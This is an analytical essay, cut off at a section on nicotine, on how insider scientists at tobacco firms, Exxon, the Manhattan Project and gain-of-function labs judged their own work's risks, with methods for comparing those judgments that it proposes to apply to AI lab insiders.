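# How tobacco, Exxon, nuclear and virology scientists judged the risks of their own work, and what this suggests about AI labs

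## What is being compared and how gaps in risk judgment are measured

Scientists who build or study a dangerous thing usually know it better than anyone else, but they also tend to depend on it for a salary, a grant or a reputation. Over the past century, governments, courts and the public have had to decide how far to trust such scientists about several technologies. They now face the same question with frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because much of what outsiders know about the dangers of those models comes from the people who train them.

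Most of the historical evidence comes from four precedents. Tobacco companies employed chemists and biologists and funded university research during the decades when epidemiologists established that smoking causes lung cancer. The harm fell on the companies' customers, who already numbered in the millions.

The oil company Exxon ran its own research on carbon dioxide and climate from the late 1970s. Its scientists projected how much burning fossil fuels would warm the planet.

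The physicists who built the first atomic bombs in the American Manhattan Project, and their successors in the weapons laboratories, had to judge devices that nobody had yet exploded. They predicted yield, the energy of a nuclear explosion given as the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. Some also asked whether a bomb could set fire to the atmosphere.

The fourth precedent is gain-of-function research, which here means experiments that scientists expect to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Critics fear that a laboratory-acquired infection, which a worker catches from material handled in a laboratory, could spread outside and start a pandemic.

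Many scientists at the AI labs speak openly about the danger. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including some senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). That September, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

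### Insiders, outside experts and private judgment

An insider is a scientist paid by a company, government or other funder to do the work whose risk is in question. An outside expert has relevant scientific knowledge and no direct stake in whether the work continues. Private judgment means what an insider believed, as far as internal papers, letters, confidential surveys or later testimony show.

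Outside experts in this strict sense can be hard to find. In 1999 two groups of physicists assessed whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States could destroy the planet. The next year the physicist Adrian Kent criticised both reports and asked for earlier debates "involving experts with no stake in the experiments under consideration" (quoted in AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*). Brookhaven's director had convened one of the groups. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published the other group's report. CERN also builds colliders, so a physicist there had some reason to care whether the public came to fear collisions, even with no job at Brookhaven to protect. Former employees are similarly hard to classify, as are researchers who share a field and its funders with the people whose work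 they assess.

Working closely on a technology can make a scientist more worried about it than an outsider, or less. *The Certainty Trough*, a chapter by the sociologist MacKenzie (1998), calls it an oversimplification to assume that the people closest to a technology trust it most. In the pattern that gives the chapter its title, the people who produce the knowledge are fairly uncertain because they have seen the awkward results. People who are committed to the technology but get the results from others are the least uncertain, and those hostile to it are more uncertain again. Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found this pattern too simple as well. Producers and users of climate models were hard to tell apart, and the modellers were sometimes less able than some users to identify their models' shortcomings. The cases therefore have to test whether insiders underestimate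 risk.

### Three comparisons

People who say that an industry "got the risk wrong" or "knew all along" may have quite different comparisons in mind.

- The insider-outsider gap is the difference between insiders' private judgment of a risk and outside experts' judgment of it at the same date.
- The private-public gap is the difference between what insiders believed and what they or their employer said publicly.
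- Forecast error is the difference between what insiders predicted and what happened.

These measures can differ widely within a single case. In an invented example, a company makes an industrial solvent, and in 1970 its toxicologists privately expect 2 in every 100 workers who handle it for twenty years to develop liver disease. University toxicologists publish the same figure that year, but the company's safety leaflet gives 2 in 10,000. By 1990, health records show that 6 in 100 developed the disease. There is no insider-outsider gap, but the private-public gap is a factor of 100. The forecast error is a factor of 3 for both groups of toxicologists.

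Suppose the case is the same except that the company's toxicologists sincerely believe the leaflet's figure of 2 in 10,000. The private-public gap disappears, the insider-outsider gap becomes a factor of 100, and the forecast error grows to a factor of 300. Because the leaflet and the number of workers who fall ill are unchanged, someone with only the public record could not tell the two versions apart. This is why internal papers are such important evidence. The remedies also differ. A law forcing the company to disclose its estimates would have helped the workers in the first version but not in the second, where the toxicologists had nothing alarming to disclose and only an outside review could have caught their mistake.

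### Ratios and powers of ten

Subtraction is a poor way to compare small probabilities. An estimate of 0.1% and an estimate of 0.001% lie less than a tenth of a percentage point apart, but the first is a hundred times the second. A ratio brings this out:

gap = (outside experts' probability) ÷ (insiders' probability)

A ratio of 1 means insiders and outsiders agree. A ratio above 1 means the insiders see less danger than the outsiders do, and a ratio below 1 means they see more. If outside experts put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10 and insiders put it at 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 100. Because these ratios can run into the millions, it is often easier to use their base-10 logarithms, which count powers of ten. A ratio of 100 is a gap of two powers of ten, a ratio of 1/100 is a gap of minus two, and a ratio of 3 is a gap of about half a power of ten. The private-public gap is calculated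 the same way, with the public figure replacing one of the private ones.

The ratio understates disagreement when both estimates are close to certainty. Estimates of 90% and 99% give a ratio of only 1.1, although the first leaves a chance ten times as large that the event won't happen. Comparing odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not) solves this problem, since odds of 9 to 1 and 99 to 1 differ by a factor of 11. The ratio also fails when one side's estimate is zero. The novelist Pearl Buck recalled that Arthur Compton, who led one of the Manhattan Project's laboratories, set the highest acceptable chance of destroying the earth at about three in a million and reported that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, replied that ignition of the atmosphere was "simply impossible", which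 puts the chance at zero and leaves no way to measure the size of the disagreement.

Compton's three in a million was a limit on acceptable risk, and such limits need a separate column from estimates of the risk itself. The Brookhaven dispute illustrates the difference. The report that CERN published calculated at most a 2 in 100 million chance that the collider would produce dangerous strangelets, hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves, and described that bound as safe. Kent accepted that figure and calculated that it meant 120 expected deaths over ten years, more than any regulator would allow from a radiation leak, for example. Kent proposed a limit of one in a quadrillion per year. That is about six orders of magnitude stricter than the report's bound per year of running, and none of the difference concerns how likely the catastrophe was.

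To be comparable, two estimates must also refer to the same event, deadline and conditions. Statements about AI often fail this test. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) sets Hubinger's figure beside two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50%, with no time limit in the statement cited. A figure of 70% within three years, attributed to Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assumed no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports an expert panel's results from May and June 2026 on a different event, a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Assuming slow progress, the figures were 0.08%, 1% and 2%.

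Depending on which of those numbers we use in the division, Hubinger could appear to agree with the panel or to be more than a hundred times as worried. Extinction through AI within ten years would also count as a catastrophe before 2050, so anyone who gives the first more than 10% must give the second more than 10% too. That is at least twice the median expert's 5%, even assuming rapid progress. Insiders are usually suspected of understating risk, but here the insider's estimate is higher. However, this compares one person with a panel, and the panel includes people from the AI industry, so it is an imperfect stand-in for outside experts.

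### What one outcome can show

Forecast error requires only a prediction and a result, but it is the hardest of the three comparisons to make for a one-off event. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, reprinted from 1975) gives the example of nuclear war in the 1960s. Someone might have put the chance of war at zero, 7% or 98.6%, and nobody could now prove any of these estimates wrong, because the absence of war refutes only an estimate of 100%.

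A safe outcome does little to vindicate people who said that a thing was safe, whereas a disaster is strong evidence against them. In the example of insiders who say 1 in 1,000 and outside experts who say 1 in 10, a disaster is a hundred times as probable on the outsiders' view, so a fair judge who saw one should move a long way towards the outsiders. If no disaster happens, that result was only 1.11 times as probable on the insiders' view (0.999 against 0.9), which is hardly evidence at all. It would take about 45 independent trials without a disaster to favour the insiders as strongly as a single disaster favours the outsiders. The imbalance is worse for risks to the whole planet because, as AI Impacts points out about the ignition of the atmosphere, the bad result would leave no survivors to observe it.

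This problem is worse for some precedents than for others. Epidemiologists can measure the rate at which smoking kills. Instruments can measure warming and bomb yields, so we can calculate how far a prediction was too high or too low. Estimates of the risk of a laboratory pandemic, an ignited atmosphere or extinction through AI can't be checked this way.

When no single event will settle who judged a risk correctly, researchers can still test people on many smaller predictions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the others were "superforecasters" with proven records of accurate prediction. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had resolved, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups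 about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These scores measure skill on questions that resolve within three years, and they don't show how far that skill carries over to predicting catastrophes decades away.

### Hindsight

Anyone who studies old risk judgments knows what happened afterward, and that knowledge distorts how they assess those judgments. Fischhoff gave people 150-word accounts of little-known events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and asked them for the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some people also read a sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened, which was often false. People who read only the account gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average,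 compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. In all 24 such comparisons, people gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. The odds increased most for unlikely outcomes. In further experiments, people who knew the outcome overestimated both what they would have known without being told and what others had actually known.

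Later work has made the effect look less dramatic. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. One, with 890 participants, succeeded in 2021, and the other two failed in 2024 and 2025. The bias probably exists, but we shouldn't blame it for every harsh judgment of the past. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it.

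Risk judgments should be compared with others made at the same time. A projection that Exxon's scientists made in 1982 should be compared with what university climatologists projected that year, and a tobacco chemist's 1953 memo with the epidemiology of 1953. A later consensus can be used to measure forecast error, but it can't show whether insiders lagged behind their contemporaries. Dates also affect how reliable testimony is. Buck published the conversation with Compton in 1959 and Bethe's denial dates from 1976, long after the first bomb test had left the atmosphere intact. A calculation written down before the test would be better evidence of what Compton or Bethe believed in 1945.

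### How the cases were chosen

Tobacco, Exxon, nuclear weapons and gain-of-function virology are useful precedents because in each, scientists close to a serious hazard left some record of what they thought of it, and other scientists judged the same hazard. They are not a random sample, though. Tobacco and Exxon are famous because they ended in scandal, and studying scandals makes concealment look normal for scientists with something to lose.

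*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) showed how such a choice can create a false pattern. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid economic growth had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast and kept their trade unions weak. Many concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries for labour repression, including slow growers, and the relationship disappeared. Repression accounted for 7% of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative. Governments of slow-growing countries, which the earlier studies had left out, had repressed their workers just as often.

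Geddes also tried a sample of only East Asian countries, in which repression seemed to account for 56% of the variation. The countries were chosen by region rather than growth, but the sample was still biased because East Asian economies grew unusually fast. Studies of industry scientists have a similar problem. A historian may choose companies only because their internal papers are public, but papers mostly become public through lawsuits and leaks, which tend to follow a scandal. Far fewer papers are public from companies whose scientists judged a hazard correctly, said so and saw the product changed.

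It is harder to agree on the right comparison group for risk judgments than for economic growth, because the World Bank publishes a list of countries but nobody has a list of all the scientists who ever worked on something dangerous. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on selection bias in case studies, observes that such disputes often stall over the appropriate frame of comparison. The best available correction is to compare the notorious cases with some in which scientists raised the alarm about their own work, and to distrust any mechanism that appears in both. If money and loyalty to an employer were just as strong where scientists spoke up as where they kept quiet, they cannot by themselves explain the silence.

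## How company archives reveal what industry scientists believed

Company scientists wrote their memos for colleagues and managers, and outsiders can read them today mostly because somebody sued the company. In an American civil case, each side must show the other the relevant papers it holds, a process called discovery. That does not make the papers public, since a judge can order both sides to keep them confidential. Most archives of internal company papers exist because a judge refused to order confidentiality or a settlement required the company to publish.

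### How the papers became public

The tobacco archive began in 1994, when an anonymous sender mailed internal papers of the cigarette company Brown and Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public*, Glantz recalls working with the university's library to put about 10,000 pages online.

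The lawsuits produced far more documents. Minnesota sued the cigarette companies in 1994, and the court made them hand over millions of pages. The May 1998 settlement opened these papers to the public in two depositories, one in Minneapolis and one in Guildford, England, for British American Tobacco's papers. That November, the largest manufacturers signed a settlement with 46 other states that required them to post documents online. British American Tobacco opened the Guildford depository in 1999 and, according to Glantz, spied on the researchers who used it.

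UCSF founded its Industry Documents Library in 2002 to hold the tobacco papers (James, *Small but Mighty Collections from the UCSF Industry Documents Library*). In September 2024 the tobacco section contained 17.6 million documents, with 102.5 million pages (Glantz 2024, *UCSF adds 213,762 new documents to Juul collection*). It has since grown to about 20 million documents, but roughly a quarter come from the e-cigarette company Juul Labs and are not evidence of what cigarette chemists thought in the 1950s. The whole library, which also covers opioids, chemicals, food and fossil fuels, passed 26 million documents in 2025 (Tasker, *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review*).

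The fossil fuel papers are a tiny part of UCSF's Industry Documents Library. UCSF opened the section in June 2019 with just over 1,000 documents that the Climate Investigations Center had gathered over two decades, as DeSmog reported in *UCSF Adds Fossil Fuels To Industry Documents Library* (2019). Oxford researchers later built a search tool on the section's documents, which covers about 14,000 pages. The tobacco section has about 7,000 times as many pages.

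Companies sometimes donate their papers to archives. The ExxonMobil Historical Collection at the University of Texas at Austin covers Standard Oil, Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil, formed by the 1999 merger (UT Austin, 2015). A donor can choose which papers to leave out, whereas a company under a court order risks punishment for withholding them. The news organisation Inside Climate News made other Exxon papers public in 2015, and ExxonMobil then posted many of them itself to show that reporters had quoted them selectively.

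### From a memo to a belief

An alarming sentence in a company file does not by itself show what any scientist believed. The Exxon papers that Supran and Oreskes (2017) examined in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* illustrate the steps needed to infer a scientist's beliefs from such a sentence.

A historian first needs to know who wrote a paper and when. An internal Exxon briefing from 1982 stated that there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the earth was warming. That was a reasonable opinion at the time, but it would have been a strange one in 2002, twelve years after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had concluded that warming was real.

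The intended reader matters too, because people write memos to get something from the reader. In 1978 an Exxon employee who asked managers for "a credible scientific team" on carbon dioxide promised that the research would have "great public relations value". Someone who wants a budget has a reason to make a problem sound serious, while someone briefing executives about a threat to their main product may have a reason to play it down.

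The kind of belief a company paper can reveal depends on its author's role. Andrew Callegari had published on how fossil fuels affect the climate as a university researcher before he joined Exxon in 1980. He took over its carbon dioxide research the next year, so his technical judgments are good evidence of what Exxon's specialists thought. The company's 1988–89 communications plan aimed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions", which is evidence of what Exxon wanted the public to hear.

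A company document may give its author's own view or report the prevailing view in the field. A 1979 Exxon study introduced a list of predictions, including dramatic environmental effects before 2050, with the words "The most widely held theory is that". This wording describes the field's view, and the study added that existing climate models were very uncertain. The 1982 briefing used the words "Our best estimate" before stating that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C. That is much closer to a statement of the writers' own belief.

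Even a scientist's own calculation may not show what the scientist believed, because people can run a model without trusting it. The blog Exploring the Problem Space makes this objection to a 2023 test of Exxon's projections against later temperatures. One reason to take this objection seriously is that in 1978 the Exxon scientist James Black stressed the shortcomings of climate models to managers before showing them a projection from one.

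Several papers that agree are better evidence than one, provided that none was copied from another. A warning that melting Antarctic ice could raise the sea by about 5 metres appears in a 1980 Exxon memo and again, almost word for word, in the 1982 briefing. The briefing shows that nobody had cut the sentence, but adds little independent support. A 1983 status report by Mobil, then a separate company, is more useful. It put the warming from doubled carbon dioxide at 1.7 to 3.3°C if natural feedbacks did not offset it.

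The last step is to compare the insiders' belief with outside science from the same year. At a company conference in 1984, the Exxon scientist Henry Shaw showed a table that made this comparison. Exxon expected 1.3 to 3.1°C of warming, and leading research institutions projected 1.5 to 4.5°C. Exxon's range was somewhat lower but overlapped with most of the outside range, so this document suggests a small gap between insiders and outsiders.

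### Counting documents

ExxonMobil accused its critics of building a case from a few well-chosen memos and invited the public to "Read all of these documents and make up your own mind". Supran and Oreskes responded with content analysis, in which researchers assign every document in a set to a category under written rules. They compared advertorials (paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles) from *The New York Times* with the publications that ExxonMobil had listed in its own defence, the internal papers then in dispute and some other company publications.

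Supran and Oreskes asked whether each of the 187 documents acknowledged or doubted that global warming is real and caused by humans. Some did both, and many took no position.

| Type of document | Dates | Total | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal papers | 1977–2002 | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 1982–2014 | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
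| Other publications | 1980–2014 | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials | 1989–2004 | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position on human-caused climate change, 21 expressed only doubt. Supran and Oreskes also found doubt about whether the problem could be solved at an acceptable cost in 64% of all advertorials, compared with 9% of internal papers and 3% of peer-reviewed ones. Twenty-four documents mentioned the possibility that climate policy would leave fossil fuel reserves unusable, but none was an advertorial. They concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public, although it had not suppressed its research, much of which appeared in journals.

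The 80% figure for internal papers depends on a rule about dates. For documents up to 1990, Supran and Oreskes did not count doubt that the world was warming, and for documents up to 1995, they did not count doubt that humans were responsible. The IPCC first reached each conclusion in those years, and they wanted to avoid blaming people for doubts that were reasonable at the time. Nearly all the internal papers predate 1990, so the rule affects them most. Without it, only 3 of 18 internal papers simply acknowledged human-caused warming, 11 both acknowledged and doubted it, and 4 only doubted it.

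The rule is sensible, since insiders should be compared with their contemporaries, but the two sets of numbers support different claims about what the insiders believed. Several of the internal authors expected carbon dioxide to warm the planet but doubted that the warming was yet large enough to detect. It is therefore fair to say that in 1980 Exxon's scientists expected climate change to happen, but an overstatement to say that they "knew climate change was happening".

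Most of the internal papers are years older than the advertorials, so a difference between the two might reflect a change of mind. The peer-reviewed publications are a better comparison because they overlap in time with the advertorials, and Supran and Oreskes found that the two contradicted each other in the same years. However, one ExxonMobil scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, co-wrote 52 of the 72 publications, so the 83% in the table largely reflects work by him and his co-authors.

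### ExxonMobil's criticism and the reply

ExxonMobil hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University, to review Supran and Oreskes's study, and filed her review in a Texas court in March 2018. According to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*, her main complaint was that the people who sorted the documents knew what the study was meant to find. They were the investigators and an affiliated graduate student, and Oreskes had already said on Twitter in 2015 that Exxon misled the public. Neuendorf also objected that the study treated Exxon and Mobil as one company even for the years before they merged. She also said, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*, that Supran and Oreskes had no data on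 how the public received the advertisements.

In 2020 Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, repeated the point about the merger in the journal that had published the study. He added that Supran and Oreskes had examined only a small fraction of the companies' advertorials, drawn from a collection compiled by the campaign group Greenpeace, as Inside Climate News reported in *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (2020). Inside Climate News is a party to the dispute.

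Supran and Oreskes responded to the sampling complaint with new data. For *Addendum to 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020), they searched newspaper databases and assembled 1,448 advertisements, most of which had nothing to do with climate. For 1989 to 2004, the period of the original study, they found 39 advertorials that took a position on human-caused warming. Of these, 28 (72%) expressed only doubt, compared with 81% in the original study. Across all years from 1972 to 2009, the share was 51%, partly because later advertorials acknowledged the problem indirectly by discussing ways to cut emissions. The contrast is weaker in the larger sample but still very large.

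The objection about the merger has more force than Supran and Oreskes allowed. Most of the internal papers came from Exxon, whereas Mobil placed the newspaper advertorials before 1999. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) argued that the merged company had inherited responsibility for both predecessors. That may settle who should answer for the advertisements, but it doesn't show that Mobil, or the people who spoke for it, privately believed something else. Mobil's 1983 report is better evidence of this, because it shows that Mobil's own staff knew the mainstream science.

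Evidence from after the merger avoids this problem. In 2002 Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, said in a speech that the company did not believe science had established a link between fossil fuels and warming. That year, a peer-reviewed paper on the company's list of publications warned that unchecked emissions could eventually warm the planet about as much as the last ice age had cooled it.

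Neuendorf's complaint about biased coders still applies. Supran and Oreskes tested their coding by independently classifying 36 of the documents, and they agreed on the overall position of 89%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.85. The two applied the rules consistently, but if they shared a bias, they could agree and both be wrong. Eight research assistants helped remove irrelevant advertisements for the addendum, but Supran and Oreskes again judged the positions themselves. People outside the study could repeat the classification with the company names and document types removed.

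Such a test might shift the percentages, but it is unlikely to close the gap. Only 1 of the 47 peer-reviewed publications that took a position was classified as expressing unreasonable doubt, compared with 21 of 26 advertorials. Bias could explain that difference only if it had distorted the classification of most of the advertorials or a great many of the papers. *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) later used algorithms to compare the wording of 180 company documents, and again found that the company stressed some terms and topics in public and avoided others. The algorithms' output did not depend on the researchers' opinion of Exxon, though the researchers still chose the documents and interpreted the results.

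Each side also attacked the other's motives. Supran and Oreskes criticised Swarup for not disclosing that ExxonMobil had paid for Neuendorf's review, although the review stated this. ExxonMobil suggested that its critics were motivated by money. Oreskes and Supran (2017) replied in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* that Oreskes had received no extra payment for the work. The Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity, did help to finance the study, however. None of this affects the counts, which anyone can check against the documents.

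### Searching with language models

Nobody can read 20 million documents the way two researchers can read 187, so most historians rely on keyword searches, which miss any paper whose author used a different word. In March 2025, researchers at Oxford released the Climate Accountability Research Assistant (CLARA), which is built on UCSF's fossil fuel documents. A user asks a question in plain language, and a language model searches the papers and writes a short report with citations, according to the University of Oxford's *Climate law* (2025). The magazine Raconteur describes context as CLARA's advantage over keyword search, since the model looks for passages relevant to the question whatever their wording.

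Researchers have begun to publish findings from this kind of search. *Assessing early oil industry awareness of the impacts of fossil fuels* (2026) used a language-model agent to look for what oil companies knew about coral reefs. It reports that large fossil fuel producers knew by the 1980s that their products could harm corals by warming and acidifying the oceans, raising sea levels and strengthening storms, and that the companies later funded efforts to downplay the damage.

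Readers can easily check whether a cited paper supports the model's claim, but citations don't show which relevant papers the model missed. To measure that, researchers need a collection that people have already read and labelled, so that they can count how many of the relevant papers the model retrieves. They also need to check whether the model can tell an author's own estimate from a summary of someone else's, because confusing the two is the easiest mistake to make when inferring from a memo what its author believed.

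In 2024 Gordon Lichtstein, a student fellow at UCSF, studied how accurately software converts poor scans and handwriting into text. A page that the software misreads may never appear in a search. He also looked for bias in language-model summaries using sentiment analysis, which scores the emotional tone of writing. A summary with a more alarmed tone than the original document could make the document's author seem more worried than he was. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *New Endo Documents Added; Juul Labs Collection reaches 4 million documents* (2025) describes both projects.

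The user's question can also introduce bias. One of Oxford's sample questions for CLARA is when fossil fuel companies became aware that they were harming the environment. This assumes that they did, and may lead the model to collect papers by worried authors. A fairer search would also look for papers whose authors thought the danger was small.

### What the archives leave out

Searching an archive won't turn up papers that a company destroyed. In 2002 an Australian judge ruled that British American Tobacco's Australian subsidiary had destroyed thousands of documents that a smoker with lung cancer needed for her lawsuit. An appeal court overturned the ruling later that year, but the case showed how hard it is to find out what a missing file contained or why someone got rid of it. Papers can also go missing by accident. When the Minnesota depository closed in 2021, UCSF found that its collection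 lacked some of the files and videos held there, and it began adding them in 2023.

Other papers survive but stay secret because of legal privilege, which protects confidential communication between lawyers and their clients. A company can exploit this by sending scientific reports through its lawyers. In 1998 the Minnesota court ordered the cigarette companies to release about 39,000 documents they had claimed were privileged, after finding evidence that they had abused the protection. Other companies may have made similar claims that no court examined.

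Lawyers also influence what scientists write in the first place. A scientist who expects a hostile lawyer to read a memo may use vaguer words or make a phone call instead. Papers written before a company feared lawsuits are therefore likely to be more candid than later ones. If the files contain no memos expressing worry after the first big lawsuit, the scientists may have changed their minds, or they may just have stopped writing their worries down.

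The papers that become public get very unequal attention. For Connecticut's case against the tobacco industry in 1998, the state's lawyers assembled 116 documents under the title "Statement of Defendants' Misrepresentations". The lawyers chose these documents to show misrepresentation, so anyone who starts from them will find it. In a hypothetical case, a company's scientists write 1,000 memos about a hazard and express alarm in 50 of them. If lawyers publicise 40 of those 50 and 10 of the others, alarm appears in 80% of the publicised memos, compared with 5% of all 1,000. Each of the 40 is still good evidence of what its author thought, but together they don't show how common the worry was.

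The Exxon study has the same limit. Its 32 internal papers are a very small sample of what a large oil company wrote about carbon dioxide over two decades. Inside Climate News had published 28 of them and ExxonMobil had offered 22 in its own defence, and neither chose them at random. Most of the papers were on both lists, however, so it is hard to dismiss them as one side's selection.

A single memo is weak evidence of what a whole company believed. In the 1979 study, Exxon staff listed dramatic environmental effects before 2050, but in a 1981 report they wrote that nobody had yet proved the problem serious enough to need immediate action. Quoting only one of these would make Exxon look either frightened or complacent. It is safer to attribute a belief to a particular author and date, then find out separately which managers read the document and what they did about it.

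## Tobacco company scientists on smoking and cancer

In 1953, many doctors doubted that smoking causes lung cancer, so a tobacco chemist who also doubted it was not unusual. By the late 1960s, nearly all doctors would have disagreed with him.

### Outside opinion from 1950 to 1964

In 1950 several teams published case-control studies, which compare the past habits of people with a disease with those of similar people without it. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill interviewed patients in London hospitals. They found that 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of 649 men with other illnesses. The odds that a man smoked were therefore about 14 times as high in the cancer group. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham found a similar association in American patients.

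Such studies leave room for doubt because patients may misremember how much they smoked, and smokers may differ from other people in some way that itself causes cancer. In 1953 Graham and Wynder produced cancer in mice with tobacco tar. That November, Time's *Medicine* quoted the surgeon Alton Ochsner as saying they had "proven beyond any doubt" that the tar contains a cancer-producing agent. Two months later David Rutstein, a Harvard professor of preventive medicine, surveyed the research and called the association between smoking and cancer very clear. But he added, "We don't know that tobacco smoke causes cancer", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cancer Related to Smoking, Medical School Man Reports*.

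Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society recorded the smoking habits of about 188,000 men aged 50 to 70 and then tracked their deaths, so that faulty memory would not distort the results. By November 1954, 8,105 of the men had died. *CAUSE OF LUNG CANCER*, a newspaper report of June 1955, said that proven lung cancer was 90 times as common among men who smoked 40 cigarettes a day as among non-smokers. That same month, Wilhelm Hueper of the US National Cancer Institute, who had spent much of his career studying cancers caused by industrial chemicals, said he did not believe that smoking was a major cause of lung cancer. He complained of "defects and inconsistencies" in the evidence (*CAUSES OF LUNG CANCER*).

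Official bodies began to accept the link in 1957. An article in The Atlantic Monthly listed several that had done so before 1962, including Britain's Medical Research Council, the US Public Health Service and the World Health Organization. Many practising doctors took longer. In November 1959, the Journal of the American Medical Association published a review by the US Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, that blamed smoking for much of the rise in lung cancer. Two weeks later, an editorial in the same journal replied that neither side had enough evidence for an all-or-nothing position.

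In March 1962 a nine-member committee of Britain's Royal College of Physicians concluded that smoking is a cause of lung cancer. It reported that heavy cigarette smokers might have 30 times the death rate of non-smokers, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Report Shows Ratio Of Smoking & Lung Cancer*. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Smoking and Health* followed on 11 January 1964. In the foreword, Burney's successor, Luther Terry, wrote that he had asked a committee to reach definitive conclusions if it could. LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber (2024) write in *Clearing the Air* that the committee reviewed some 7,000 studies in thirteen months. Terry had chosen members with no expertise in smoking and health so that none would have a position to defend. LeMaistre served on the committee, so the book is partly a participant's account.

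Gladys Kessler, the federal judge who ruled against the cigarette companies in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), dated the scientific consensus on smoking and cancer to the 1964 Surgeon General's report. She accepted that the evidence had grown between 1953 and 1964, but not that there was a consensus before the report. But most specialists had probably made up their minds by about 1958.

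### What company scientists wrote in private

In February 1953 Claude Teague, a young chemist at R.J. Reynolds, finished a survey of the literature on smoking and cancer that cited 78 scientific papers. He concluded that clinical studies "tend to confirm the relationship" between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. He considered the animal tests extensive but inconclusive, and thought they indicated that tobacco probably contained carcinogens. He relied on published studies, and his conclusions were close to what Rutstein, a careful outsider, told the public eleven months later. Teague stayed at the company for 35 years and eventually became a director of research.

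In 1956 Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, reported finding several polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a family of compounds that includes known animal carcinogens, in the smoke of the company's Camel cigarettes. He wrote that Reynolds needed a way to remove all or nearly all of them. In 1959 he saw "a distinct possibility" that they would cause cancer in the human respiratory system. In a 1962 paper he judged the evidence that cigarette smoke was a health hazard to be overwhelming and the evidence against it scant. The paper also reviewed research funded by the industry's own committee, including work that had isolated carcinogens from smoke and produced tumours with it, according to SourceWatch's *1962 Analysis of the Smoking and Health Problem*. Rodgman's wording grew stronger over these six years at about the same pace as that of outside experts.

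Helmut Wakeham, research director at Philip Morris, told colleagues in 1961 that nearly every class of compound in smoke contained carcinogens, so removing one or two classes would not solve the problem. A memorandum at Liggett and Myers that year listed cancer-causing, cancer-promoting and poisonous materials in cigarette tobacco.

These papers were publicised mostly by lawyers, so a report from 1958 is a better guide to how common such views were. Three scientists from the British tobacco industry, H. R. Bentley, D. G. I. Felton and W. W. Reid, toured the United States and Canada to find out what people in the field thought. They wrote that, with one exception, the people they met "believe that smoking causes lung cancer". The exception was Harry Greene, a pathologist at Yale. The three scientists defined a cause broadly, counting smoking as one if it was an indispensable link in some chain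 of events that ended in cancer. Someone could therefore agree that smoking caused cancer while thinking that smoke merely made the lungs vulnerable to something else.

The visitors met scientists from inside and outside the industry, and the only one they reported as disagreeing was an academic. They had no obvious reason to exaggerate the agreement, since it was bad news for their own employers. Their report is secondhand, but it is the closest thing in the tobacco archive to a confidential survey from the 1950s, and it shows almost no difference of opinion between industry scientists and outsiders.

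### Nicotine

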